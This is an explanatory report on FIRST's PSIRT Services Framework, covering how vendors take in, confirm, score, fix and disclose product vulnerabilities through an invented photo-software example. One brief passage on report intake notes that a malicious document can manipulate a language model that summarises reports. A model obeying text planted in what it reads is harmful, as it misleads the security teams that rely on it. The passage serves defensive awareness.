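# The FIRST PSIRT Services Framework and maturity models for product security teams

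## What is a product security incident response team, and what is the FIRST framework?

A product security incident response team (PSIRT) is the group in a company that receives reports of security flaws in the company's products, gets those flaws fixed and tells customers what to do. Panasonic, Sony and many other makers of hardware and software have one. In 2018 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, published a catalogue of the services such a team can offer. The current edition, FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2020), is a 91-page document intended to help companies build, maintain and extend their teams.

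FIRST's members are mostly response teams. Membership passed 820 teams in more than 110 countries during 2025, according to SecurityBrief US's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026). Members include government bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and groups inside companies such as Google, Airbus and Samsung.

A company needs a PSIRT to take in reports of flaws in its products, find the people who know the code and follow each report until it is resolved. ISO (2018), the international standards body, holds that modern software is too complex to produce without vulnerabilities. FIRST observes that most reports reach a company only after it has released the product, and by then the developers have often moved on to other projects.

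### The basic terms

The framework defines a vulnerability as a weakness in software, hardware or an online service that someone can exploit. ISO defines it as a behaviour or set of conditions that violates an explicit or implicit security policy. An ordinary bug might make a program print the wrong total, while a vulnerability might let an attacker read other people's files or take a service offline. ISO's definition makes it clearer that calling a behaviour a vulnerability requires some idea of what the product was supposed to protect.

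The finder is the person or organisation that identifies a potential vulnerability, such as a researcher, security company, hacker, ordinary user or government. The vendor is whoever developed the product or is responsible for maintaining it. Products can be free, so volunteers who maintain an open-source library are vendors too. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC in the United States, is an optional third party that helps finders and vendors handle and disclose a vulnerability.

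An embargo is a hold on publishing the details of a vulnerability until the affected vendors can release an update or a workaround. It is meant to protect customers, who would otherwise learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers and have nothing to install.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known vulnerabilities. Each entry has an identification number, a description and at least one public reference, so that vendors, customers and newspapers know they are referring to the same flaw. More than 500 organisations can now assign the numbers, up from 26 in the programme's earlier days. In June 2026 FIRST forecast a record of about 66,000 new entries for the year, and attributed the surge to AI and to the growing number of organisations in the CVE programme. It added that exploitable risk had stayed flat, so the extra entries mean more work for PSIRTs but not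 necessarily more danger for users. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST maintains, rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10.

Suppose a student discovers that a specially written web request can take over a popular home router. The student is the finder and the router's maker is the vendor. If the maker ignores the student's emails, the student can turn to CERT/CC as coordinator. The three might agree to an embargo of a few weeks while the maker prepares an update. When the update is ready, the maker publishes a notice with the flaw's CVE number and CVSS score.

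### Product teams and computer security teams

The computer security incident response team (CSIRT) is older and more common than the PSIRT. It protects an organisation's own systems and networks, or those of a country or sector, while a PSIRT looks after what the organisation makes or sells. The router maker may well have both. Its PSIRT would handle the student's report, because the vulnerable routers are in customers' homes. Its CSIRT would respond if an intruder stole passwords from the company's own mail server.

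FIRST's *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* (2019) calls an in-house team an enterprise CSIRT. A coordinating CSIRT is the single point of contact for a group of organisations, such as the members of a national research network, and a national CSIRT does this for a country. In Japan, for example, Panasonic PSIRT is a product team and JPCERT/CC is a national coordinating CSIRT. JPCERT/CC and a software industry group translated FIRST's *PSIRT Services Framework* into Japanese, and the PSIRTs of Panasonic and Sony reviewed the translation.

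PSIRTs and CSIRTs do many of the same things. The CSIRT framework has a service area for vulnerability management, which covers report intake, analysis, coordination and disclosure in much the same way as a PSIRT would do them. It also covers work that has no real counterpart in a PSIRT, such as watching logs and sensors for signs of intrusion, examining forensic evidence and restoring damaged systems. A CSIRT can usually repair its own organisation's server directly, but a PSIRT has to give customers a fix they can install on machines the vendor does not run. It therefore has to plan which product versions still get updates, by what route and how often.

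CSIRTs also depend on PSIRTs. Many CSIRTs warn the organisations they serve about vulnerabilities, and FIRST notes that these warnings almost always rely on information from vendors' PSIRTs. If a vendor's notice is late or vague, the CSIRT's warning will probably be late or vague too.

People still use the names CSIRT and PSIRT loosely. The ISO standard on vulnerability handling, for example, has a clause headed "Vendor CSIRT or PSIRT", which suggests that a vendor can use either name. In 2022 volunteers at FIRST started a project to settle the terms, and FIRST's *Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks* (2024) now defines four basic types: CSIRTs, PSIRTs, security operations centres, and information sharing and analysis centres. The volunteers left national and sectoral variants for later versions.

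### How the framework came about

FIRST began work on services frameworks for CSIRTs in 2013 and published the first one in 2017. FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* (2018) explains that, during this work, it became clear that PSIRTs offer "quite different services" and typically operate in quite different environments. People from product security teams therefore met through FIRST to write a separate framework, and version 1.0 came out in the summer of 2018.

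FIRST published a companion a year later. The *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Maturity Document* (2019) sorts the services into three levels, from a newly founded team to an advanced one, and is written in a much chattier tone ("So you've been told you need to have a PSIRT. Yay?"). Version 1.1 of the framework appeared in spring 2020. It keeps all 28 services, and the only visible change to them is that the "security patch release management plan" became the "remedy release management plan". "Remedy" is broader than "patch" because it can also mean a configuration change.

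FIRST intended its services frameworks as a foundation for training material, but teams soon used them for other purposes, especially to draw up a new team's first list of services.

Version 1.1 is the latest version of FIRST's *PSIRT Services Framework*. The framework's web page still carried that text in April 2026, and FIRST announced no revision in its news between then and mid-November. The CSIRT framework got more attention over the same months, when a FIRST working group completed metrics for all five of that framework's service areas. FIRST's *PSIRT SIG*, a special interest group, is responsible for the product side, and its mission includes continued development of the PSIRT framework. In 2022 the group also planned to publish a way of assessing a PSIRT's maturity.

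### Who wrote it, and what standing it has

Annex 2 of version 1.1 lists 18 contributors from 13 companies. Three worked for Red Hat, two each for Dell, Intel and Siemens, and one each for Broadcom, Honeywell, Johnson Controls, Lenovo, MetLife, NetApp, NVIDIA, Oracle and SAP. All of these companies except MetLife, an insurer, are large vendors of technology or industrial products. None of the listed affiliations is with a coordinator, a university or a small software firm. Two contributors, Peter Allor of Red Hat and Josh Dembling of Intel, were co-chairs of the special interest group in 2022.

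The list is a reason to read the framework as an account of good practice as seen from inside big companies. A finder might have had different priorities, and a firm with five engineers might have wanted a shorter document. However, FIRST says it strives to include feedback from all sectors, and people who run large PSIRTs are the obvious ones to ask how a PSIRT works.

The framework is guidance and has no certification scheme. In a notice at the front, FIRST describes the contents as what it "believes are best practices", offers them for informational purposes only and disclaims liability for any damage from their use. Teams can choose their own model and build the capabilities their circumstances call for. There is no minimum set of services that a company must offer before it can say it has a PSIRT, and it can say it follows the framework without passing an audit.

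### How the document is organised

The framework has four levels. Service areas contain services, services contain functions, and some functions contain sub-functions. Version 1.0 listed 84 functions under 28 services. Most entries state a purpose for the work and an outcome, which is what the company should have when the work is done.

The service area on training and education shows how detailed the framework is. It contains a service for training the PSIRT itself. That service includes a function for training on tools, which has a sub-function on tools that track third-party components, meaning other people's software inside a product. The sub-function's purpose is to identify such tools so that the team learns of vulnerabilities in the components. Its outcome is a staff able to track the components in every product the company has shipped. The reason FIRST gives is that customers often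 do not know what third-party software a product contains, so they rely on the vendor for the fix.

The framework describes operational foundations before the service areas. These are what a company should plan and put in place so that a PSIRT can work. FIRST divides them into strategic, tactical and operational components.

| Part of the framework | Subject | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations: strategic | Backing and purpose | Executive sponsorship; stakeholders; charter; organisational model; management and stakeholder support |
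| Foundations: tactical | Means | Budget; staff; resources and tools |
| Foundations: operational | Rules and self-assessment | Policies and procedures; evaluation and improvements |
| 1. Stakeholder ecosystem management | Relations inside and outside the company | Internal stakeholders; finders; communities and partner organisations; downstream stakeholders; communications during incidents; recognition and rewards for finders; metrics |
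| 2. Vulnerability discovery | Learning that a flaw exists | Intake of reports; unreported vulnerabilities; vulnerabilities in components; new vulnerabilities; metrics |
| 3. Vulnerability triage and analysis | Deciding whether a report is right | Qualification; established finders; reproduction |
| 4. Remediation | Fixing the flaw | Release plan for remedies; remediation; incident handling; metrics |
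| 5. Vulnerability disclosure | Telling those affected | Notification; coordination; disclosure; metrics |
| 6. Training and education | Preparing people for their part | Training for the PSIRT, developers, testers and other stakeholders; feedback |

Areas 2 to 5 cover the handling of a single vulnerability, from the first report to the public notice. Areas 1 and 6 have no fixed place in that sequence, because a team has to maintain its contacts and training whether or not a case is open.

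The framework describes what a PSIRT does. FIRST left how to do it to two further levels, tasks and actions, which it put in an accompanying document so that it could update them more often. For instance, the framework calls for a "well-defined and secure means" of passing information between a finder and the vendor, but leaves the choice of means open. In the maturity document, FIRST gives new teams more concrete advice, recommending a published email address with an encryption key and mentioning web forms as another common choice. Because the framework doesn't prescribe methods, chip makers and cloud companies can both use it, but two vendors can also follow it and treat the same student with the same router flaw very differently.

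### The two ISO standards

Two international standards cover much of the same material as the framework. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with disclosure, which means receiving vulnerability reports and publishing information about remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 deals with handling, which includes work such as verifying a report and developing the remedy. ISO (2019) intends vendors to use the two together, and its text on handling includes a clause on a PSIRT's mission, responsibilities and staff. Both standards set requirements as well as recommendations. The framework sets no requirements, but it covers more topics, including budgets, training and relations with other companies. It takes its definitions of vulnerability, vendor, finder and several other terms from older editions of the standards, ISO (2014) on disclosure and ISO (2013) on handling. ISO withdrew the 2014 text in October 2018 and the 2013 text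 in October 2019, so neither was in force when version 1.1 of the framework came out in spring 2020. This has little practical effect, though the current disclosure standard lists a "reporter" among the roles where FIRST has a finder. The differences are likely to grow. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2025), the responsible working group, circulated new drafts of both standards for comment until January 2026, and ISO plans to replace the 2019 text on handling with a third edition, under a title that covers both handling and disclosure.

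## How does a report become a confirmed vulnerability?

Service Areas 2 and 3 of the framework cover the period from when someone notices a flaw to when the vendor confirms it. The PSIRT has to take in the report, decide whether it describes a security problem, reproduce the problem in a test, and find out which products have it.

In this invented example, a company makes three products that display photographs. Anyone can upload pictures to its web gallery. Its desktop editor opens pictures already stored on the user's computer. Its wi-fi picture frame, which the company stopped supporting last year, shows whatever pictures people email to it. All three products read image files with the same open-source library. A researcher discovers that a specially made picture causes the library to write data outside the memory it has reserved. An attacker can sometimes use this kind of error, called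 memory corruption, to make a program run the attacker's own instructions.

### Receiving the report

The researcher must first find out whom to tell. FIRST recommends that a PSIRT put its contact details in product documentation, on the company's website and in the main lists of response teams. The company should also reserve obvious addresses such as psirt@ and security@. Staff in other departments need to know about the team, because customers may report flaws to the support desk and journalists may call the press office. FIRST expects these steps to bring in more reports and leave no one grounds to claim that the team was unavailable.

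A report can contain a working attack or details of a customer's network, so FIRST wants vendors to offer encryption. A team can state which channel it prefers, but it still has to watch the others, including general inboxes and the company's social media accounts.

A report can itself be an attack. PSIRT staff regularly open files from strangers, which makes them an easy target. In the example, the attachment is a picture that corrupts memory, and an employee's mail program might well use the same library to show a preview. FIRST advises teams to process reports in isolation and leaves the method to them. One way is to use a computer with no connection to the company's network.

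Isolation of that kind does not help much if the team uses a language model to summarise its reports. In a June 2026 FIRST podcast, Cheng-Lin Yang and Lily Chen of the security company CyCraft discussed how a single malicious document can influence a model's reasoning and change the output it gives a security team. The resulting summary would be wrong, so someone still has to read the original report.

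Acknowledging a report takes minutes, even though analysing it can take a long time. A prompt reply shows the finder that the vendor takes the report seriously, without committing the vendor to a view on whether the report is right. FIRST wants each company to set response times in an internal agreement and does not suggest a number of hours or days.

In the example, the researcher uses the company's web form on a Monday morning. The employee on duty replies that afternoon and moves the picture, unopened, to an isolated computer.

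### Flaws that nobody reports to the vendor

Some finders publish a flaw without telling the vendor, so FIRST advises PSIRTs to look for flaws as well as wait for reports. One place to look is exploit databases, which collect code for attacking particular products. If the team finds a working exploit there, it may decide to contact customers straight away.

The team can get earlier warning from conference programmes by reading the abstracts and contacting a speaker before the talk to ask whether its products are affected, or whether the speaker tried to report a flaw and failed. A talk about a weakness in a common protocol can affect the vendor's products even if the speaker has never heard of the vendor. FIRST also suggests following the blogs, papers and mailing-list posts of finders who know the vendor's products well.

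News reports are mainly useful after a serious accident, when journalists may hear of it before the vendor does. FIRST says the purpose of monitoring them is "refuting" that a product vulnerability contributed to the accident. A better aim would be to find out whether one did, because the team can't know that yet.

The vendor can also test its own products. FIRST suggests using automated scanners and penetration tests, in which testers attack a product as an outsider would, both before and after release. It also recommends extra testing of critical components from suppliers. When the vendor finds a vulnerability itself, it can choose its own timetable because no outside finder is waiting to publish. In the maturity document, FIRST counts this as an advantage because staff can fit the fix into a normal release and work normal hours. Under the framework's stricter rule, vendors should treat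 internal discoveries that affect users like outside reports, which includes scoring and reporting them. That rule seems right for serious flaws, because an attacker could find the same flaw independently.

Products also inherit flaws from their components, which may come from outside suppliers, open-source projects, or another department of the same company. FIRST recommends keeping a bill of materials for every product, a list of its components with their suppliers and versions. When a supplier announces a flaw, the PSIRT can search these lists to see which products contain the affected component.

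The team hears of most such flaws by subscribing to suppliers' advisories and to the mailing lists of open-source projects. For components whose suppliers publish no advisories or have gone out of business, FIRST suggests commercial services or the National Vulnerability Database, a public database run by NIST, the US standards agency. Other departments of the same company rarely publish advisories, so the PSIRT has to arrange for them to report flaws to it directly.

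FIRST recommends automatically forwarding vulnerability notices to the developers of the affected products, who can often just follow the supplier's instructions and include the fix in their next release. The PSIRT should take over when customers will have to do something to get a fixed version.

This kind of monitoring only catches flaws that someone has already made public. In the example, nobody had announced the flaw in the image library, so the company depended on the researcher's report.

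### Opening a case and applying the bug bar

A case is the record a team uses to follow a report until it is resolved. Teams that receive many reports may check whether each one is valid before opening a case, while teams that receive few may open a case for every report. Opening a case immediately leaves a record of every decision, while checking first saves paperwork on invalid reports. A team that checks first should still count its rejections, because FIRST recommends using the numbers of accepted and rejected reports to improve the criteria for accepting them.

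The company in the example gets about five reports a month, so it opens a case as soon as it has replied to the researcher.

The PSIRT, or sometimes the engineers who built the product, then has to decide whether the report describes a vulnerability. The finder may have made an error or mistaken an intended feature for a flaw. Whoever decides should apply the company's bug bar, the written criteria for which bugs count as security vulnerabilities and how urgent they are.

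FIRST recommends writing the bug bar before the product is released, teaching it to developers and using the same one across all product teams. A bug bar written in advance is probably harder to relax when a fix would delay a launch. FIRST expects teams to revise it often and asks them to tell finders and colleagues when they do.

The framework's entry on bug bars has no sample criteria and deals mostly with CVSS scores. CVSS can rank vulnerabilities, but it isn't much help in deciding whether something is a vulnerability. Suppose someone complains that strangers can see an album in the web gallery. This is a serious leak if the owner made the album private, but the gallery is working as intended if the owner made it public. As with ISO's definition of a vulnerability, the answer depends on what the gallery is supposed to protect.

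In the example, the bug bar covers any bug that lets someone run code, see or change another person's private pictures, or disable a product. A bug that shows a picture in the wrong colours does not qualify. The researcher says the malicious picture crashes the gallery and might let an attacker run code. This would meet the bar if true, so the team provisionally accepts the report.

### The fast lane for established finders

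Some finders send a vendor many good reports over the years. FIRST suggests keeping a database of finders and the outcomes of their reports, and letting reports from the best finders skip qualification and triage. These reports would go straight to engineers, who would look for the cause and write a fix. FIRST gives the example of a finder who runs custom fuzzing tools, which feed a program large amounts of malformed data, and reports the resulting crashes without a write-up or demonstration. If the vendor knows the finder and expects to fix most of what they report, it can consider skipping the vetting.

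This saves time for the people who would have checked the report and gets a fix to customers sooner. It also makes the vendor more likely to finish before the finder's publication deadline. The benefit is largest when a finder sends many reports and almost all of them are right.

FIRST doesn't discuss the risks of relying on a finder's record. A finder with a good record can still send a wrong report. FIRST's condition is that the vendor will fix "the majority" of a finder's issues, which a finder could meet even if four in ten of their reports were wrong. Engineers would then spend time fixing problems that don't exist, or misjudge how severe a real one is. An impostor could also write in a trusted finder's name, and a newcomer's report of a more serious flaw might have to wait while engineers work on a trusted finder's minor one.

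In the maturity document, FIRST describes a more cautious version, in which reports from proven researchers may get priority and skip the early triage steps but still go to analysis before a fix. This keeps most of the speed, and somebody still looks at the flaw before the company changes its code. It is probably the better default, with going directly to a fix reserved for cases such as fuzzing crashes, where engineers can see the fault almost immediately.

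Vendors can also help newcomers by publishing what a report needs to include. FIRST suggests a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the platforms tested and a proof of concept (a small demonstration that the attack works). The researcher in the example has never written to the company before but has included all four, and the report goes through every step.

### Reproducing the flaw

Reproducing a flaw means triggering it again under controlled conditions. This tests whether the report is correct and shows what the attack needs in order to work.

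A PSIRT will not have the skills to reproduce every issue reported to it, so FIRST recommends agreeing in advance with product teams on who will help. A dedicated person is best, but if the budget doesn't allow for one, the company should at least have a list of experts who can join at short notice. Whoever helps needs tools such as a debugger, which shows what a program is doing step by step, and up-to-date licences for the products.

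The team should test the exploit in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, because the exploit may do more than the finder claims. The team also has to protect the reports and exploits, since a collection of working attacks on unfixed products would be very valuable to a thief. FIRST recommends encrypting them, limiting access to people who need them, and storing them where an intruder on the company's main network can't reach them.

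In the example, an engineer installs the gallery on a virtual machine with no network connection and uploads the picture, and the gallery crashes. The debugger shows that the picture file declares a smaller size than it has. The library reserves memory for the declared size and then copies in all the data. The engineer changes the extra data and gets the gallery to run a harmless test program, which confirms that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it to run code.

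Many reports are hard to confirm. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives the example of an intermittent crash that shows signs of memory corruption but that nobody can reproduce. An analyst can give such a report the lowest confidence rating, which multiplies its score by 0.92. This only lowers a score of 9.8 to 9.1, so a report of a very severe flaw stays near the top of the list even if the team could not confirm it.

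### Finding variants and other affected products

The engineers who reproduce a flaw should also look for variants, which are other ways to trigger the same mistake or a closely related one. FIRST points out that finders don't always know everything about a product, and its engineers may find further ways to exploit the flaw. In the example, the engineer finds the same missing size check in the library's code for a second image format. If the company added the check only for the reported format, an attacker could compare the old and new code and guess where else to look.

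The team then has to identify the other affected products and versions. The company's bills of materials list the library as a component of the gallery and the editor. The frame is older than the company's first bill of materials, so an engineer searches its source code and finds the library there too.

According to FIRST, the intended outcome of this work is a complete fix across supported products. The frame is no longer supported, but it is still worth checking. FIRST leaves the PSIRT and the business to decide whether to fix an unsupported product, and suggests that the decision could depend on how severe the flaw is, which they can't assess unless someone has checked the frame.

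### Calculating the CVSS score

The team now scores the flaw. A vendor can use its own scale, but FIRST wants it to use the same one for every report and to have a good explanation for customers if it doesn't use CVSS.

A CVSS base score describes the features of a vulnerability that stay the same over time and for every user. In version 3.1, the analyst picks a value for each of eight metrics and writes them as a string of abbreviations. The string for the flaw in the web gallery is AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H. FIRST has published a number for all but one of these values.

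| Metric | Value | Reason in the example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network (N) | The picture arrives over the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low (L) | The attack works every time | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None (N) | Uploading needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None (N) | The gallery opens the picture by itself to make a thumbnail | 0.85 |
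| Scope (S) | Unchanged (U) | The attacker gains control of the gallery and nothing beyond it | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High (H) | The attacker can read all the pictures | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | High (H) | The attacker can change all the pictures | 0.56 |
| Availability (A) | High (H) | The attacker can shut the gallery down | 0.56 |

The formula has one part for impact and one for exploitability, meaning how easy the attack is. With an unchanged scope, the calculation is:

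- Impact sub-score = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.9148
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Impact + exploitability = 9.760
- Base score = 9.760, rounded up to one decimal place = 9.8

The formula caps the total at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Scores of 9.0 or higher are Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

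Because of the multiplication in the first line, each further loss adds less to the sub-score than the one before. One High value gives a sub-score of 0.56, two give about 0.81 and three give about 0.91. If the attacker could read the pictures but not change them or shut down the gallery, the base score would be 7.5.

Multipliers such as 6.42 and 8.22 come from fitting the CVSS formula to expert ratings, not from physical measurements. FIRST explains that the group responsible for CVSS sorted real vulnerabilities into low, medium, high and critical, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those ratings. The group accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw that the experts would call High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, and the difference between 9.8 and 9.6 means very little.

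The same flaw can have different scores in different products. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) uses an image library as an example. An analyst scoring the library alone should assume a reasonable worst case, in which a program accepts pictures from strangers over a network and passes them to the library unchecked. Each vendor should then calculate a new score for its own product. The attack vector becomes Local if the product opens only local files, and the score is 0 if the product never calls the faulty function.

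In the invented case, the frame gets 9.8, the same as the gallery, because anyone can email it a picture and it opens the picture automatically. The editor opens only local files and the user must choose to open one, so its attack vector is Local (0.55) and user interaction is Required (0.62). Exploitability drops to 1.835, and the editor's base score is 7.8. The company can publish a score for each product as long as it states which product each score applies to. If it publishes only one score, FIRST requires it to use the highest.

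Analysts also disagree about the metric values. NIST compares its values with those of vendors, and its *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) covers 40 vulnerabilities in products from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. NIST and JetBrains agreed on 228 of 320 values, or 71%. For one flaw, JetBrains rated the attack complexity High, but NIST rated it Low because its analyst saw no sign of conditions that would make the attack difficult. Some of the disagreement probably arises because a vendor can see its own code, while NIST often has only a public description. Such disagreement is a good reason for vendors to publish the string of values, as FIRST requires, so that others can see where the ratings differ.

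### Severity and priority

The main criticism of CVSS is that companies use base scores to decide what to fix first, but too many vulnerabilities have high scores for this to work well. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)*, more than half of all CVE entries score 7 or above and more than 96% score at least 4. A threshold can therefore include almost every vulnerability. For example, the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants to show that their systems have no vulnerability with a score of 4.0 or more.

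A base score also doesn't indicate whether anyone is attacking the flaw. Only 3 to 5% of CVE entries have known exploits, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*. A company that works through its list from the highest score down will spend much of its time on flaws with no known exploitation.

FIRST largely agrees with the critics and replies that the base score was never meant to be used alone. The score measures severity, and users should add information about threats and their own systems. Dave Dugal of FIRST said in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here's what's changed* that a company with only base scores does not know which issue to patch first. With threat information, it can put a flaw that attackers are already using ahead of one with no known exploit.

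FIRST released CVSS 4.0, the current version of the standard, on 1 November 2023, although many organisations still use 3.1. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) introduces labels that show what a score includes. CVSS-B is a base score alone, CVSS-BT adds threat information, CVSS-BE adds information about the user's environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. A flaw like the one in the gallery has a base score of 9.3 under version 4.0. FIRST calculates a score of 8.7 for a customer who keeps the vulnerable system behind a firewall, and 7.7 if the customer also has a system that recognises and blocks the attack.

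The reply fairly describes how FIRST wants people to use CVSS, but it leaves most of the work to customers. Vendors typically publish only a base score because they don't know how each customer has set up the product. The customer then needs a reasonably accurate list of its systems and someone with time to adjust the scores. Adjustments in older versions of CVSS also had fairly little effect. In version 3.1, marking a 9.8 flaw as having no known exploit lowers it to 9.0, which is still Critical.

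A PSIRT ranking its own cases can learn about exploits from the databases it monitors, and it may know how many customers have each product. FIRST excludes the number of customers from CVSS. It maintains a separate Exploit Prediction Scoring System, and put a new version into service in June 2026. A sensible bug bar would probably use the CVSS score alongside evidence of attacks and the number of people at risk.

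The company in the example ranks the gallery first, because it has the highest score and by far the most users, and the editor second. The frame is harder to rank. Its score is as high as the gallery's and several thousand are still in people's homes, but the company no longer has anyone assigned to maintain it.

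## How is a confirmed flaw fixed and announced?

After confirming a flaw, a vendor has to choose, test and deliver a remedy and tell customers about it. Service Area 4 of the framework covers the remedy, and Service 5.3, in the disclosure area, covers the announcement.

In the invented example, engineers confirmed the flaw in the image library on Wednesday, two days after the researcher's report. They scored it 9.8 in the web gallery and the discontinued picture frame, and 7.8 in the desktop editor.

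### Choosing a remedy

FIRST wants engineers to find the root cause, which is the mistake in the design or code that made the attack possible. Blocking only the researcher's picture would do little, because an attacker could easily make another. In the example, the root cause is the library's missing size check, and the fix is to add one for both image formats.

The engineers may also conclude that there is nothing to fix. FIRST asks teams to have a way of rejecting reports even at this late stage, for example when the report describes a false positive or a "security design flaw". Rejecting design flaws seems odd, because a bad design can harm customers as much as bad code, and under the same service FIRST tells engineers to look for design flaws when searching for the root cause.

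In its maturity document, FIRST advises weighing costs and benefits, and mentions two alternatives to changing the code: giving customers instructions that limit the risk, or not delivering a fix at all.

A workaround is a step that reduces the danger while engineers prepare the fix, but it usually takes something away from users. On Wednesday afternoon the company stops the gallery from accepting the two affected image formats. This blocks the attack, though some photographers complain. Owners of the frame could switch off its email function and load pictures from a memory card. The editor has no good workaround, since the company can only advise people not to open pictures from strangers, and some will open them anyway.

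### Supported versions and delivery

To know which versions need the fix, a vendor needs an inventory of everything it has released and the date support for each product ends. It also has to check its contracts, because some customers pay for an extended warranty or for maintenance of an old version. The company in the example supports versions 5 and 6 of the editor. It no longer supports version 4, but one newspaper has a maintenance contract for it, so the engineers prepare the fix for all three versions. The company decides to offer the version 4 fix to everyone, since it has to write and test that fix for the newspaper anyway.

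According to FIRST, most vendors publish advisories only for versions they still support. Customers with an older version may therefore hear nothing and wrongly assume they are safe. FIRST says vendors should publish the lifetime of every product where customers can easily find it.

The company also has to get the fix onto customers' machines. Some products update themselves, others need the customer to install the update, and a few need a visit from a technician. The gallery runs on the company's own servers, so the engineers install the fix there on Friday and allow the two image formats again. The editor downloads updates automatically and asks the user before installing them. The frame is the hardest to update because its owner has to copy a file to a memory card and restart the frame.

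### Testing the remedy

FIRST recommends that quality assurance staff and security testers check a remedy and any workaround before release. They should confirm that the remedy removes every instance of the flaw in every affected version and has not broken anything else. A quality assurance engineer or team then signs off on the remedy. FIRST wants this to be part of the vendor's normal testing, which probably makes it harder to skip under time pressure.

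Where possible, the finder should also test the remedy, because the finder knows the attack and has no stake in the fix being finished. In the example, the company sends a test version of the editor to the researcher, who finds that a picture with an enormous declared width still crashes it. The library multiplies width by height to get the size, but the result is too large for the space allotted to it. The stored number ends up small, so the picture passes the new check.

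The engineers correct this in a day. The gallery has been running the incomplete fix since Friday, though, so they have to update it again. They had good reason to hurry with the gallery, but they could have kept blocking the two formats until the researcher had finished.

### Regular and emergency releases

FIRST advises vendors to release remedies on a regular schedule. Large customers test an update before they install it on thousands of machines, and a schedule lets them plan that work. But a finished fix may wait for weeks while customers remain exposed. In urgent cases, vendors release the fix outside the schedule, which is known as an out-of-band release. FIRST wants them to write down in advance what justifies one.

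The company releases editor updates on the first Tuesday of each month, and the next one is almost four weeks away. Its internal limit for fixing a High flaw is 45 days, and nobody has seen an attack, so the PSIRT decides to wait for the regular release. It also says nothing publicly about the gallery yet, because an announcement would lead attackers to the library while the editor is still vulnerable. The volunteers who maintain the library agree to the same date.

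### Accepting the risk of a late fix

The frame is a bigger problem because the company allows 14 days to fix a Critical flaw, even in old products, and the product manager estimates that an update will take two engineers several weeks.

When a vendor misses its own deadline, FIRST recommends a formal process for accepting the risk, which it defines as acknowledging the risk and taking no action unless it occurs. The vendor should decide beforehand who has the authority to accept the risk, such as the chief security officer or a risk manager, and who else must know. Someone then estimates the likely harm and enters it, with any recommendations, in the risk register, the vendor's central list of risks.

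In the example, the chief security officer signs the entry on the second Friday. The entry lists a flaw scored 9.8, several thousand frames in people's homes and no known attacks. The officer orders a review in 30 days, or immediately if anyone attacks a frame.

This procedure prevents a flaw from being forgotten and gives one senior person a reason to ask hard questions before signing. Its weakness is that the officer accepts a risk that falls mostly on the frame's owners, who have not agreed to it and don't know about it. FIRST says that a PSIRT should give customers enough information to judge the risks to their own systems. But the stated outcome of the process is transparency "across the organization", and none of its steps involves telling customers that the company has accepted a risk. The company could have told the owners to switch off email as soon as it knew the fix would be late,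 though it would have had to word the warning carefully to avoid giving away the flaw in the editor.

### Handling a flaw that is under attack

FIRST recommends a faster process for flaws that attackers are already using, flaws that someone has published without coordinating with the vendor, and zero-days. A zero-day is usually a flaw that attackers know about before the vendor has a fix.

On Wednesday of the third week, several people call the company's support desk because their frames are showing advertisements. An engineer examines one frame and finds a picture that exploits the flaw in the library. The chief security officer's acceptance no longer applies, and the PSIRT declares an emergency.

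The team opens a situation room, which can be a physical room, a secure online meeting or both. FIRST suggests including the PSIRT, lawyers, press officers, developers, customer support and suppliers. Everyone should already know their role from training and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary emergency. FIRST also reminds planners to think about food and accommodation in case the emergency lasts for days.

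The people in the room collect and analyse information about the attack, try to limit the damage, and record what they learned and did. In the example, they decide to release the editor update on Thursday, 12 days early, because anyone who obtains the malicious picture could adapt it to attack the editor. They also assign two engineers to the frame. Owners will have to switch off email until those engineers finish.

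One person acts as the central contact and keeps everyone up to date. FIRST wants all statements to journalists and on social media to go through authorised channels. This lowers the risk that an employee will give wrong advice or reveal details that help attackers. Managers should step in if one department is holding up another.

Afterwards the PSIRT holds a postmortem, a review of what went wrong and what the company should change. FIRST suggests asking which step in development could have prevented the flaw. At the company, the PSIRT finds that nobody had tested the library with malformed pictures, and that the frame was missing from the bills of materials. It also finds that whoever wrote the risk register entry had assumed attacks were unlikely because none were known, even though nobody at the company had been looking for attacks on frames.

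### Writing the advisory

An advisory is a notice that tells users about a vulnerability, the products affected and what to do. FIRST recommends deciding in advance which events require one, who will review it and whether managers have to approve it. The vendor should publish its advisories on a public web page, and can also send them by email subscription or news feed.

The PSIRT also needs a procedure for getting a CVE number. In the example, the library's maintainers get two numbers, one for each image format, and the company uses those numbers in its advisory.

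FIRST's template has the seven fields below.

| Field | Purpose | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Lets readers see whether the notice concerns them | Malicious pictures can take over the gallery, editor and picture frame |
| Summary | Explains the flaw and the danger | A malicious picture can run an attacker's code; attackers are using the flaw against frames |
| CVE numbers | Connect the notice with other sources | Two numbers, one for each image format |
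| Supported products: impact and status | Shows which versions are vulnerable and which have a fix | Gallery fixed; updates ready for editor versions 4, 5 and 6 |
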